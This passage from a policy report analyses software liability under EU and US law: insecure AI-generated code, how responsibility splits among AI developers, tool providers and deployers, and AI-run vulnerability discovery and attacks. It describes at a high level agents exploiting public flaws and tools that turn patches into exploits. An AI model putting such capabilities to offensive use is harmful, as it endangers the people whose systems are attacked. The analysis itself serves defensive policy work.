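Breach of the Act can also help an injured person win a liability claim. If the scalded tenant showed that the controller's shared password broke a mandatory security rule, the court would presume a defect, provided the rule was meant to prevent that kind of harm. Makers may argue that a password rule is meant to protect data, not to prevent physical injury. Breach of the Act will help only with products that go on the market after its main duties start. Until then, claimants have to rely on other rules or on what the public is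 entitled to expect.

Both laws exempt volunteers who write open-source code outside a commercial activity. A company that sells a product containing such code is liable for the code's defects, so the maker of a commercial program that includes Apache Struts would be liable for a flaw in Struts. The directive also covers programs supplied free of charge in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

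The Cyber Resilience Act goes further by giving foundations that support widely used open-source projects lighter duties and exempting them from fines. A seller that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Sharing fixes helps rivals once a fix exists, but does less to reduce the booking firm's incentive to wait for someone else to write it.

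Much of the Cyber Resilience Act may not apply to the booking firm, because the Act mostly excludes services that customers use through a browser. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers the security of larger cloud providers, but generally not firms with revenue as low as $3 million. The Cyber Resilience Act would apply if the booking firm sold an installable program or a phone app. The Act therefore usefully complements lawsuits, which mostly reach makers that host their customers' data.

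### The AI directive that the Commission withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue for harm caused by AI under national fault-based laws. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. Both companies and individuals could have used it, and it would have covered whatever losses national law covered. It could therefore have helped some victims whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, but only where an AI system was involved.

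In February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme for the year because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between governments and the European Parliament. It also wanted to simplify digital rules, and opponents thought the new product liability rules and the EU's AI Act made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, the member of the Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected that withdrawal would benefit only the largest technology companies. The Commission completed the withdrawal in October 2025.

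### Late national laws and early forecasts

At least four of the 27 member states had adopted laws to carry out the Product Liability Directive by early December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania in late summer, when twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The Netherlands and Slovakia were expected to follow in the autumn, so the total may be higher. Austria will miss the deadline, because its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

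In a country that misses the deadline, a victim generally cannot sue a company under the directive itself. Courts there will apply existing law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Someone who loses compensation because of the delay may be able to sue the state.

Forecasts of the directive's effect mostly concern lawsuits. Inside Privacy expects more claims, and so does Jones Day, which adds that insurers are already taking the new rules into account in their premiums and conditions. DIHK's *Product liability extended*, from the German chambers of commerce, predicts that people will become more willing to sue. Business leaders quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* warned that differences between national laws could fragment the single market. Germany's main industry federation objected to including software at all. All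 these forecasters advise or represent companies that would face the claims, so they have little reason to predict no effect, though their forecasts may still be right.

Supporters expect the directive to protect consumers better. According to heise online's *Update for liability law*, it will no longer matter whether a faulty part or a faulty line of code caused an accident. Clearer rules will also encourage people and businesses to adopt new technology, including AI, according to the directive's recitals.

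More claims may not make software safer. If the forecasts are right, makers of connected devices will have the strongest reason to spend more on security, while makers of products whose flaws cause only financial loss will see little change. The first real evidence will come from final appeal judgments under the directive, which member states must publish. By 9 December 2030, the Commission must report on the directive's costs and benefits and on whether companies can still buy insurance.

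## Liability for code written by AI

In organisations that have adopted AI coding tools, AI writes roughly half of the code developers commit, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells security testing, so it has an interest in the subject. Who should pay when that code is insecure depends partly on how often AI writes insecure code. Published measurements range from about one task in eight to three in four.

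### How often AI-generated code is insecure

Veracode gives AI models 80 short programming tasks that they can complete securely or insecurely, without mentioning security. The models chose the insecure way 45% of the time in 2025, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025), and 44% by July 2026, according to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026). The best model in the 2026 update, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tests, fewer than two older OpenAI models, which had passed 72% and 70% in Veracode (2025). Models passed 83% of the tests for SQL injection, the flaw in the booking firm's search box, but only 15% of those for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser.

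Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) found more progress in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, which followed seven families of models through three generations. They asked each of 32 models to write 119 short functions, 100 times each, and ran attacks against the results. In every family, the newest generation wrote more code that both worked and resisted attack than the oldest. No family eliminated working but insecure code, and some new models brought back flaws that their predecessors had avoided.

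AI coding agents, which plan, write and run code by themselves, do much worse on large existing projects. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code around 150 real vulnerabilities and asked agents to rewrite it from descriptions that never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on the original flaw still succeeded. Six leading agents wrote working code for 74–91% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25%.

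Newer models do better. Compagna (2026) ran a similar test for the security company Endor Labs in September, described in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. After Compagna removed answers that the agents had copied or remembered from the original fix, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote working and secure code for 34.1% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 for 36.9%.

The choice of tasks explains much of the disagreement, as the results for a single model show.

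| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What the researchers asked for | Code that worked but was insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | A short function, with no mention of security | 13% |
| Wu and colleagues, with a reminder | Part of a real project, plus one sentence asking for secure code | 41% |
| Compagna | A change to a real project, following security best practices | 48% |
| Wu and colleagues | Part of a real project, with no mention of security | 64% |

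None of these figures is the share of all AI-generated code that is insecure. Wu and colleagues and Compagna used places in code where human programmers had already left a vulnerability, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured difficult ones. The original human code failed every one of these security tests, so a score of 25% does not show that AI is worse than people. Results on other tasks are far better. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code for 86.7% of 48 tasks.

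### Flaws in published software

Studies of real software avoid artificial tasks, but it is hard to tell which code an AI wrote. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined the 1,000 most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. It concluded that people had introduced over 75% of the vulnerabilities. AI's flaws were about as severe as people's, but attackers could exploit 86.8% of AI's flaws over a network, compared with 80.8% of people's.

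The detector that Wang and colleagues used to identify AI-generated code was right only 72% of the time. On their test data, it would have labelled about 29% of purely human code as AI-written. The human code in that data also dated from 2008–2010, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise old code. AI also wrote a large share of documentation, which can hardly contain vulnerabilities. The finding that people introduced most of the vulnerabilities is plausible, since people wrote most of the code, but it is weak evidence about whose code is safer.

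Researchers at Georgia Tech look for direct evidence by tracing published vulnerabilities back to the change that introduced them and checking whether an AI tool left its signature there, such as a co-author tag. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases among more than 43,000 security advisories. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases in January 2026, 15 in February and 35 in March.

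The count misses any code whose signature someone has removed. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that the true number was probably five to ten times higher (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*), which would be 370 to 740 cases, or at most 2% of the advisories. This small share doesn't show that AI-generated code is safe, because much of it is new and people may not have found its flaws yet. The rise during 2026 could come from more AI-generated code, worse code or more tools signing their work.

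### The rate per line and the total

A rate per line of code allows a fairer comparison. *SWE-chat* (2026) used an automatic scanner to count new security flaws in code that real users had written with and without AI agents. Code that people wrote alone had 0.12 new flaws per 1,000 lines, and code they wrote with an AI had 0.15. For "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program and the AI writes it, the rate was 0.47. The scanner raises false alarms and misses real flaws, and people who vibe code may choose different projects, so the fourfold difference may not all be due to AI.

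The number of flaws depends on the amount of code as well as the rate of flaws per line. Suppose the booking firm's programmers write 100,000 lines a year without AI and add 12 flaws, or 0.12 per 1,000 lines. If AI lets them write 300,000 lines, they add 45 flaws, although the rate rises only to 0.15. If they also stop reading the code, they add 141. To write three times as much code and still add only 12 flaws, they would need an AI whose code had a third as many flaws per line as their own.

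Counting flaws per line can also make AI look safer than it is, because AI often writes longer programs for the same job. If an AI uses twice as many lines as a person and makes the same number of mistakes per line, each feature has twice as many flaws. But some of the extra code is software that people want and would not otherwise have had, so a larger number of flaws is not entirely a loss.

### Who knows, who can prevent it and who can pay

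An AI-written program usually involves four parties. An AI developer trains the model. A coding-tool provider sells a product, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, that uses the model to write code. A deployer puts the resulting program into use, and customers rely on it. One company can have more than one of these roles, as Anthropic does when it trains its own models and sells Claude Code with them.

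| Party | What it knows | What it can do | Whether it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | How often its model makes each type of mistake | Train the model to avoid them | Usually |
| Coding-tool provider | The request, the code and often the whole project | Add instructions, scans and warnings for all users at once | Large ones can |
| Deployer | What the program is for and whose data it holds | Review, test and patch the program, and collect less data | Anything from a bank to a hobbyist |
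| Customer | Its own network and needs | Install patches and choose another product | Varies, but it rarely sees the code |

A coding tool's provider can affect how secure the generated code is, even when it did not train the model. Compagna (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 19.0% of tasks in Claude Code, and Endor Labs reported a very different result for the same model in another tool.

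Every provider could take the easy precaution of reminding its model to write secure code. Wu and colleagues added a sentence asking for code that worked and was "free of any plausible vulnerabilities". GPT-5.6 Sol's score for working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share of its code that worked fell by only 1.5 points. The reminder hardly helped DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the four models tested. A provider could put such a sentence into its tool's standing instructions, so that it applied to every user, including those who would never think to add it.

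Security instructions can also make a program less convenient. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a model that received detailed security requirements failed six tasks it had passed without them. In four of the six, the code was stricter than the task allowed, for instance by rejecting a password shorter than eight characters. Users notice at once when a program rejects their password, but not when it leaks data, so a provider that competes for users has some reason to leave security instructions out by default.

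A provider's instructions cannot replace the deployer's knowledge, however. Wu and colleagues found that the six agents did best on memory errors, which a careful programmer avoids by checking the code itself. The agents wrote working and secure code for 34% of those tasks, but for less than 1% of the tasks in which the danger was revealing information to the wrong person. The descriptions of those tasks did not say who was allowed to see what. Only the clinic or its software maker knows that a receptionist may see appointments but not test results.

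### What the tools' terms cover

Coding-tool providers have accepted some responsibility for copyright claims but not for security flaws. In late 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend business customers if someone claimed that an AI's output infringed copyright. Microsoft's promise, which included GitHub Copilot, required customers to keep its content filters on. None of these promises covered breaches caused by insecure output.

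For everything else, the terms resemble those of an ordinary software licence. The providers supply output "as is" and leave the user to judge whether it is suitable. GitHub's terms make users responsible for the Copilot suggestions they put into their code. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for individuals limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the past year's fees, although consumer law overrides such limits in some countries.

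Providers probably treat copyright and security differently because customers asked for copyright cover and its cost was easier to predict. Corporate lawyers raised copyright concerns before they would approve the tools, and a filter can block output that matches existing code. The cost of a security promise would depend on programs that the provider has never seen and on how their owners run them. Still, the copyright promises show that providers can accept liability for their tools' output if customers insist. A firm that wants similar cover for security would have to negotiate it, and few firms are large enough to do so.

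### Whether it is negligent to ship code that nobody has reviewed

Under American negligence law, liability for code written by AI depends on what the program can damage and what checking it would cost. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, estimates that Claude Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for about $10 each in Endor Labs' test. But people would have to read all the fixes to tell which were secure, which would cost about $7,800, or roughly $40 for each of about 200 tasks.

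A breach at the booking firm does $18 million of harm, so a $40 review is worth buying if it reduces the chance of a breach by more than one in 450,000. Under the Hand formula, skipping such a review would often be negligent. If the firm counted only its own $2 million loss, it would skip any $40 review that reduced the chance by less than one in 50,000. For a program that sorts holiday photos on one computer, $40 may well be too much to spend on a review.

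Automatic checks cost less than human ones. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) had four Claude models write short Python programs, ran scanners and a second AI check on them, and sent the findings back for repair. Scanner findings fell by an average of 57%, but 18% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. A defendant that had not even run a scanner would find it hard to explain why. One that ran a scanner but shipped the repaired code without checking it again would have a better defence, but not a complete one.

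Kemper (2025) argues in *When the Vibes Are Off* that only manual review can make software secure. That looks too strict for 2026, when AI models are good at finding flaws and can check one another. Wu and colleagues tested six agents and found that at least one wrote secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, while the best single agent did so for 25%. This suggests that a second model would catch some of the first one's mistakes. Courts may therefore come to expect a competent check, by either a person or a machine.

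Kemper's warning about paperwork will stay relevant for longer. An AI agent can write a convincing risk assessment for a program that nobody has assessed. Kemper calls this "vibe compliance". A safe harbour that relied on documents would reward the firm that produced them most cheaply. A court or regulator would do better to ask for the results of tests that it could repeat.

Even a careless deployer may escape liability. The victim must show that a proper check would have caught the flaw, and the economic loss rule and licence terms may also block the claim. Common practice would be a weaker defence. Even if most firms stop reviewing AI-generated code, a court can find the whole industry careless, as Learned Hand did with tugboat owners who had not fitted radios.

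### Whether a coding tool is a component under European law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the maker of the finished product. A coding tool is software and therefore a product, but it is not part of the program it writes. The code it produces is part of the program, but the directive does not treat source code by itself as a product.

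A claimant could reply that any intangible item can be a component, so a tool that delivers a finished, running module has supplied one. The tool's provider would then have a defence if the defect came from the instructions of the company that made the finished program, and it would argue that the user's prompt contained those instructions. This defence would be strong if the user had told the tool to remove the login page, but weak if the user had asked for a login page and received one that anybody could bypass.

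The claim is stronger if the product needs the AI to operate. If a heating controller sends each command to an outside AI model and cannot work without the answer, the model fits the directive's definition of a component much better. A claimant could also argue that the coding tool itself is a defective product. She would have to show that it was less safe than the public is entitled to expect, which is difficult when all competing tools make similar mistakes. No court has settled these points, because the directive does not yet apply.

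### The deployer alone, or the tool provider too

One argument for holding only the deployer liable is that the deployer decides what the program does, what data it holds and whether anyone tests it before release. The deployer can also choose its coding tool, and would have reason to demand a safer one if it faced the full cost of a breach. Victims would have a single defendant, and courts would not have to work out whether the model, the tool or the prompt caused a flaw.

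Opponents reply that deployers cannot easily judge the tools, for the same reason that hotels cannot judge booking software, and that many deployers could not pay for a breach. They also point out that a flaw that a model tends to produce appears in many programs. Zhao of Georgia Tech says that someone who finds a pattern in one AI-written program can search for it "across thousands of repositories". A provider could correct the model once, whereas thousands of deployers would each have to find and fix the flaw.

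Sharing liability would give the provider a reason to make that correction. It would also raise a problem Musser sees with software liability generally, which is that a single mistake can harm every user at once. Providers might respond by raising prices or refusing risky projects. Users could avoid both by switching to models that anyone can download and run, but then they would have no provider to sue. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that these models do not form a distinctly less secure group, so switching would not necessarily make the code less secure, but it would defeat the purpose of sharing liability.

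How the parties share liability also affects how much they spend on security. Suppose the booking firm bears all $18 million of harm from a breach and spends $250,000 a year on security. If the law made the firm's tool provider liable, regardless of fault, for half of the $16 million of external harm, the firm would bear only $10 million and would cut its spending to about $174,000. The provider might not make up the difference, since it cannot patch the firm's servers.

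A negligence rule for the provider avoids most of this problem. The deployer would stay fully liable unless the provider had failed to take a specific, reasonable precaution, such as testing each new model for well-known flaws, scanning output by default or warning users about the flaws it found. The standard would have to change often, since a precaution that suits one year's models may be useless for the next year's. But a court or regulator could start from the published tests, which already measure how often each model makes each type of mistake.

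### A professional software firm

Making only the deployer liable works fairly well in the booking firm's case. The firm has programmers who can review code, it knows who may see which data, and it has assets to lose. It can also compare tools. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 34% of the Java tasks and 9% of the PHP tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 16% and 20%. A firm that writes in PHP and pays for its breaches therefore has a reason to prefer GPT-5.6 Sol, though new releases could change which tool is better.

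Making the AI provider liable too would help mainly with mistakes that the firm could not reasonably catch. For other mistakes, it might give the firm an excuse to skip its own review. The larger problem, which predates AI, is that the firm bears too little of the harm to pay for enough review.

### An amateur with no assets

People who have never written a program can now describe an app to an AI tool and publish it the same day. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined 200 publicly available apps built with Claude Code or Lovable and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per app. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026), three chatbots wrote nine office scripts, and an AI reviewer found flaws in all nine. But Kahn and Hastings asked the reviewer for no more than five flaws per script, and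 it reported the maximum of 45, so the total reflects that limit more than the security of the scripts.

Liability for the deployer alone gives amateurs with few assets almost no incentive to secure their code. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each publish an app that has a 1% yearly chance of a breach costing its users $50,000, and each amateur has $2,000 to lose. A security check that costs $100 a year halves the risk. It reduces the expected harm to users by $250 a year but the amateur's expected liability by only $10, so the amateur does not buy it. Across all the apps, the checks would cost $1 million a year and prevent $2.5 million of harm. A tool provider that had to pay for at least 40% of the harm would find it worthwhile to run them.

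The case for sharing liability with the AI provider is strongest when an amateur builds the app, especially if the provider also hosts it and can scan it before it goes online. The provider is then the only party with the knowledge and means to secure the app and the money to pay for any harm. The main objection is that providers might shut out amateurs, most of whom will never publish anything that could hurt anyone. A rule that applied only to apps that collect other people's data would exempt an app that sorts its maker's own photos.

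Individual lawsuits would enforce such a rule poorly, because each app's users have modest losses and would have to prove where the flaw came from. A regulator could instead fine providers that published apps without a basic scan. In Europe, the Product Liability Directive would often not apply to amateurs, because it excludes products supplied outside a commercial activity.

### A company that writes its own replacement

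A clinic that pays $3,000 a year for booking software could ask an AI agent to write a substitute. In early 2026, fear that many companies would do this helped push an index of American software shares down by about 25% in three months. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, thinks the fear is exaggerated, because maintenance is usually more than half of a program's lifetime cost. Klotz expects companies to build simple tools and programs that set them apart from competitors, and to keep buying regulated and critical systems.

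The clinic would lose little legal protection, because the maker's licence would probably have capped damages at a year's fees. It would lose much more by giving up the maker's security spending, which was spread over 1,000 customers. Each customer contributed $50 a year to the $50,000 that halved the chance of a breach. If the clinic's own program had the same breach function and a breach would do $18,000 of harm, the first dollar spent on security would prevent less than four cents of expected loss, so the clinic would spend nothing and accept a 10% yearly chance of a breach. Its expected loss would be $1,800 a year, compared with $950 per customer for the shared product, including the $50 for security.

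The gap could be narrower because a small program for one clinic should be much cheaper to secure than a product for 1,000 customers, and AI makes it cheaper still. If $180 a year were enough to halve the risk, the clinic would do about as well as before. Separate programs also stop one flaw from exposing every clinic at once. But clinics that use the same AI model may end up with the same flaw, and no maker would send them all a patch.

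Patients could still sue the clinic because it holds their data. The clinic could seek compensation only from the coding-tool provider, whose terms rule out most claims. Under a rule that shared liability, the clinic could recover something if the provider had skipped a basic precaution, but not if the clinic had never tested the program or told the tool who was allowed to see patients' records.

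European law treats the clinic's choice inconsistently. The Product Liability Directive counts a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so an injured patient might be able to claim against the clinic as the program's maker. But the Cyber Resilience Act covers only products supplied on the market, so the clinic would have no duty under the Act to test the program, report vulnerabilities or provide updates, even though these duties are meant to prevent such injuries.

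## How AI-run attacks change the incentive to secure software

AI also raises the risk to human-written code, because attackers can use it to find vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

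Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted release. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access and up to $100 million of free use so they could fix their software before attackers had similar models. In October Anthropic replaced this with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for.

Outside testers confirmed part of the advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps, though the simulated networks were poorly defended. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier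 trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations disclosed 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average. But Glasswing had also greatly increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a free program that its maintainers had already scanned with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in this work is raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

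### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers now often exploit a vulnerability before the software's maker has released a patch. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the first attack came an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that it came an average of seven days before the patch in 2025. AI cannot have caused most of this change, because attacks were already preceding patches, on average, before models could do much of the work of an attack.

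Newer figures show that attacks rose during 2026, but by less than the number of known flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures doubled from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google recorded attacks on 141 different vulnerabilities in those eight months, about 18 a month, up from 11 a month in 2025. Only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 was among those attacked.

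Google's researchers think that most of the growth comes from flaws that software makers had already disclosed, possibly because AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has since found a tool built to do this. Even a rumour about a flaw may be enough for AI to find it. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, before the public patch was available.

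The speed of AI-run attacks matters most for software that customers run themselves. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a venture capital firm's newsletter, describes how one person used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents used two flaws that had been public for four days and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security firm GreyNoise counted 395 victims, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap model that anyone can download, so restricting access to the strongest models would not have prevented the attack.

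Other evidence suggests that defenders have gained more so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI currently contributes more to research than to attacks. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* predicts that the short term will be more dangerous, but that defenders will then gain the advantage as AI learns to write more secure code.

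### The booking firm under attack

Suppose AI-run attacks raise the booking firm's yearly chance of a breach, if it spends nothing on security, from 10% to 40%. The chance after spending z dollars is then

0.4/(1 + z/50,000).

The firm still bears $2 million of the $18 million of harm, so it raises its security spending from $50,000 to $150,000. The level of spending that is best for everyone rises from $250,000 to $550,000, so the firm's shortfall grows from $200,000 to $400,000.

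AI also helps the firm defend itself. If AI makes each dollar spent on defense four times as effective, the 50,000 in the formula becomes 12,500, and both amounts fall.

| | Firm's spending | Resulting chance of a breach | Best spending for everyone | Resulting chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | 5% | $250,000 | 1.67% |
| AI helps attackers only | $150,000 | 10% | $550,000 | 3.33% |
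| AI helps both equally | $87,500 | 5% | $287,500 | 1.67% |

The gap between the firm's spending and the best level rises from $200,000 to $400,000, then falls back to $200,000. The yearly cost to everyone of the firm's underspending rises from $400,000 to $800,000, then falls back to $400,000. In this formula, the gap grows with the square root of the attackers' advantage. If AI made attacks four times as likely to succeed but defensive spending only twice as effective, the gap would be about $283,000.

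The fourfold rise is invented and probably pessimistic for 2026. If the firm's risk rose by two-thirds, as the number of exploited vulnerabilities did, and defence did not improve, the gap would grow by 29%. That comparison is rough, because the number of exploited vulnerabilities does not measure how many organisations attackers broke into.

Strict liability would lead a firm that could pay all damages to spend the best amount on security in every row. But AI makes limited assets a bigger problem. If the firm is worth $8 million and AI helps only attackers, strict liability leads it to spend $350,000, $200,000 too little. Before AI, the shortfall was $100,000.

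The formula also assumes attackers do not react to what the firm does. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) treats the defender and attacker as racing to find the same flaw. The defender first decides how much to invest in testing and repair, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why speed matters. Suppose an attacker would gain $90,000 from a flaw in the booking software. Searching hard enough to find it in a year, on average, costs $10,000, and searching twice as hard costs twice as much. If the firm takes three months on average to find and fix the flaw itself, the attacker's most profitable choice is to spend $20,000, which gives a one in three chance of finding the flaw before the firm fixes it. If AI cuts the cost of searching to a quarter, the attacker still spends $20,000, but the chance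 rises to two in three. It returns to one in three if the firm also becomes four times as fast at finding and fixing the flaw.

An attacker who expects the firm to fix the flaw first often enough will not attack. At the old search cost, the firm could have made the attack unprofitable by fixing the flaw in an average of about 40 days, but at the new cost the average has to be about ten. Spending on security may therefore achieve more than the booking formula implies if attackers can tell that the firm fixes flaws quickly, though some of them will attack someone else instead.

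### Whether a court would expect AI scanning

Under the Hand formula, a firm's duty of care widens as precautions get cheaper. Suppose a firm faces AI-run attacks and has cut its chance of a breach to 10%. An AI scan would cost $20,000 a year, including the staff time to check and fix what it finds, and would lower the chance to 9.5%. It would prevent $90,000 of expected harm, of which only $10,000 would have fallen on the firm. The firm has no reason of its own to buy the scan, but a court could find it negligent for not doing so.

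Simon, Silverstein and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, expect American plaintiffs to cite the availability of AI tools as evidence of what reasonable security requires. If courts agree, businesses could owe large sums. California lets consumers claim $100 to $750 each, without proving what they lost, when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes their unencrypted personal data. For a breach affecting 100,000 Californians, that is $10 million to $75 million.

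Patching within minutes is too strict a standard for reasonable care, although the Skadden lawyers also think that regulators and customers are unlikely to accept patch cycles "measured in weeks, rather than minutes". Serious open-source flaws that Mythos Preview finds take an average of two weeks to patch, and a maker that releases a patch within minutes has hardly tested it. Inadequately tested updates can do serious damage, as CrowdStrike's did when it crashed Windows computers around the world.

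A sensible standard would depend on which tools a firm could get. In April 2026 a small software maker could not have used Mythos Preview, so a court should not blame it for failing to do so. But many commercially available models could already find large numbers of flaws. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, its customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The standard would also depend on how well the code had already been tested, because the newest scanner adds little to a program as well tested as curl but a great deal to one that nobody has checked.

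Running a scanner would not by itself clear the firm of negligence. Security Boulevard (2026) predicts that plaintiffs will also ask whether relying on automatic scanning was negligent. A firm can be careless by never scanning or by trusting a scan it had reason to doubt. The law is less clear about who pays when an AI finds a real flaw and installs a patch that damages a hospital's equipment. Most American proposals would not cover that loss, since no attacker exploited anything.

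### More flaws than people can fix

Finding a flaw is now much cheaper than dealing with it. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that the cost of a genuine finding includes the cost of checking false reports. If an AI produces 1,000 reports for $2,000, a person spends $100 checking each one, and half are genuine, each genuine flaw costs $204 before repairs. That figure would fall to $200 if the AI were free, and to $113 if 90% of the reports were genuine. The fall in false alarms that Epoch AI noticed could therefore save defenders more than a cheaper model would.

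Volunteers who maintain open-source code feel this most. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and found that 91% were genuine. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. VulnCheck (2026) reported that five months after the launch there were 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger and 202 were fixed. Most of the rest had not yet reached a maintainer, and some maintainers patch without announcing it, so the low number of fixes reflects the backlog of findings waiting to be reported more than maintainers' diligence.

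Firms that only have to install patches are also falling behind. In 2025, organisations fully fixed 26% of the vulnerabilities on the American government's list of actively exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before, according to Verizon figures cited in *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026). They fixed the flaws they got to about as fast as before, but their workload had grown by 78%.

Some makers have responded to worthless AI-written reports by making flaws harder to report. Many makers pay outside researchers a bounty for each flaw, and the platforms that run these programmes have introduced deposits, submission limits and demands for proof. The curl project ended its bounty in January 2026. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out that such rules burden honest researchers but not attackers, who never use the platform. In their model, the rules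 raise profit for a maker struggling to process reports but lower it for one mainly concerned about a breach, because fewer researchers take part and attackers find more flaws first. Liability makes breaches more expensive for makers, so it should give them more reason to keep accepting reports and to pay people to read them.

No software maker can fix every flaw at once, so reasonable care has to include fixing them in a sensible order. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and lets them defer the others. The deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and agencies can leave the least urgent flaws until the next major upgrade. A court could use a similar scheme to judge a software maker. Since attackers use so few of the disclosed flaws, most deferrals do no harm. But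 Sistany warns that the deferred flaws are not a random sample, because firms tend to postpone the repairs that cost most. A flaw that is expensive to fix because much of the system depends on it is often valuable to an attacker for the same reason.

### Whether liability discourages looking

When a firm scans its software, it creates a record of the flaws it finds, and that record can be used as evidence. A victim who obtains a list showing that the firm rated a flaw as serious and postponed the repair has much of the evidence needed to sue. If the law punishes only firms that knew of their flaws, a duty Sistany calls "a tax on looking", the easiest way to comply is to look for fewer flaws.

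Suppose the booking firm has a 10% yearly chance of a breach without a scan. A scan would lead it to fix flaws that account for two percentage points of that chance, and would also find flaws, accounting for another two points, that it cannot fix this year. The table shows the firm's expected yearly loss from a breach under three rules, excluding the price of the scan.

| Rule | Without a scan | With a scan |
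|---|---|---|
| Firm pays for others' losses only if it knew of the flaw | $200,000 | $480,000 |
| Strict liability | $1,800,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Negligence, where reasonable care means scanning and fixing the worst flaws first | $520,000 | $160,000 |

Under the knowledge-based rule, scanning more than doubles the firm's expected loss, so the firm does not scan, even though a scan would prevent $360,000 of harm a year. The Solarium bill's 90-day clock had this weakness. Under strict liability, the firm scans because not knowing about a defect does not protect it. The firm also scans under the negligence rule, because the court asks what the firm should have known. The $520,000 figure is based on the assumption that a firm that skipped the scan pays for others' losses only in the breaches that a scan would have prevented.

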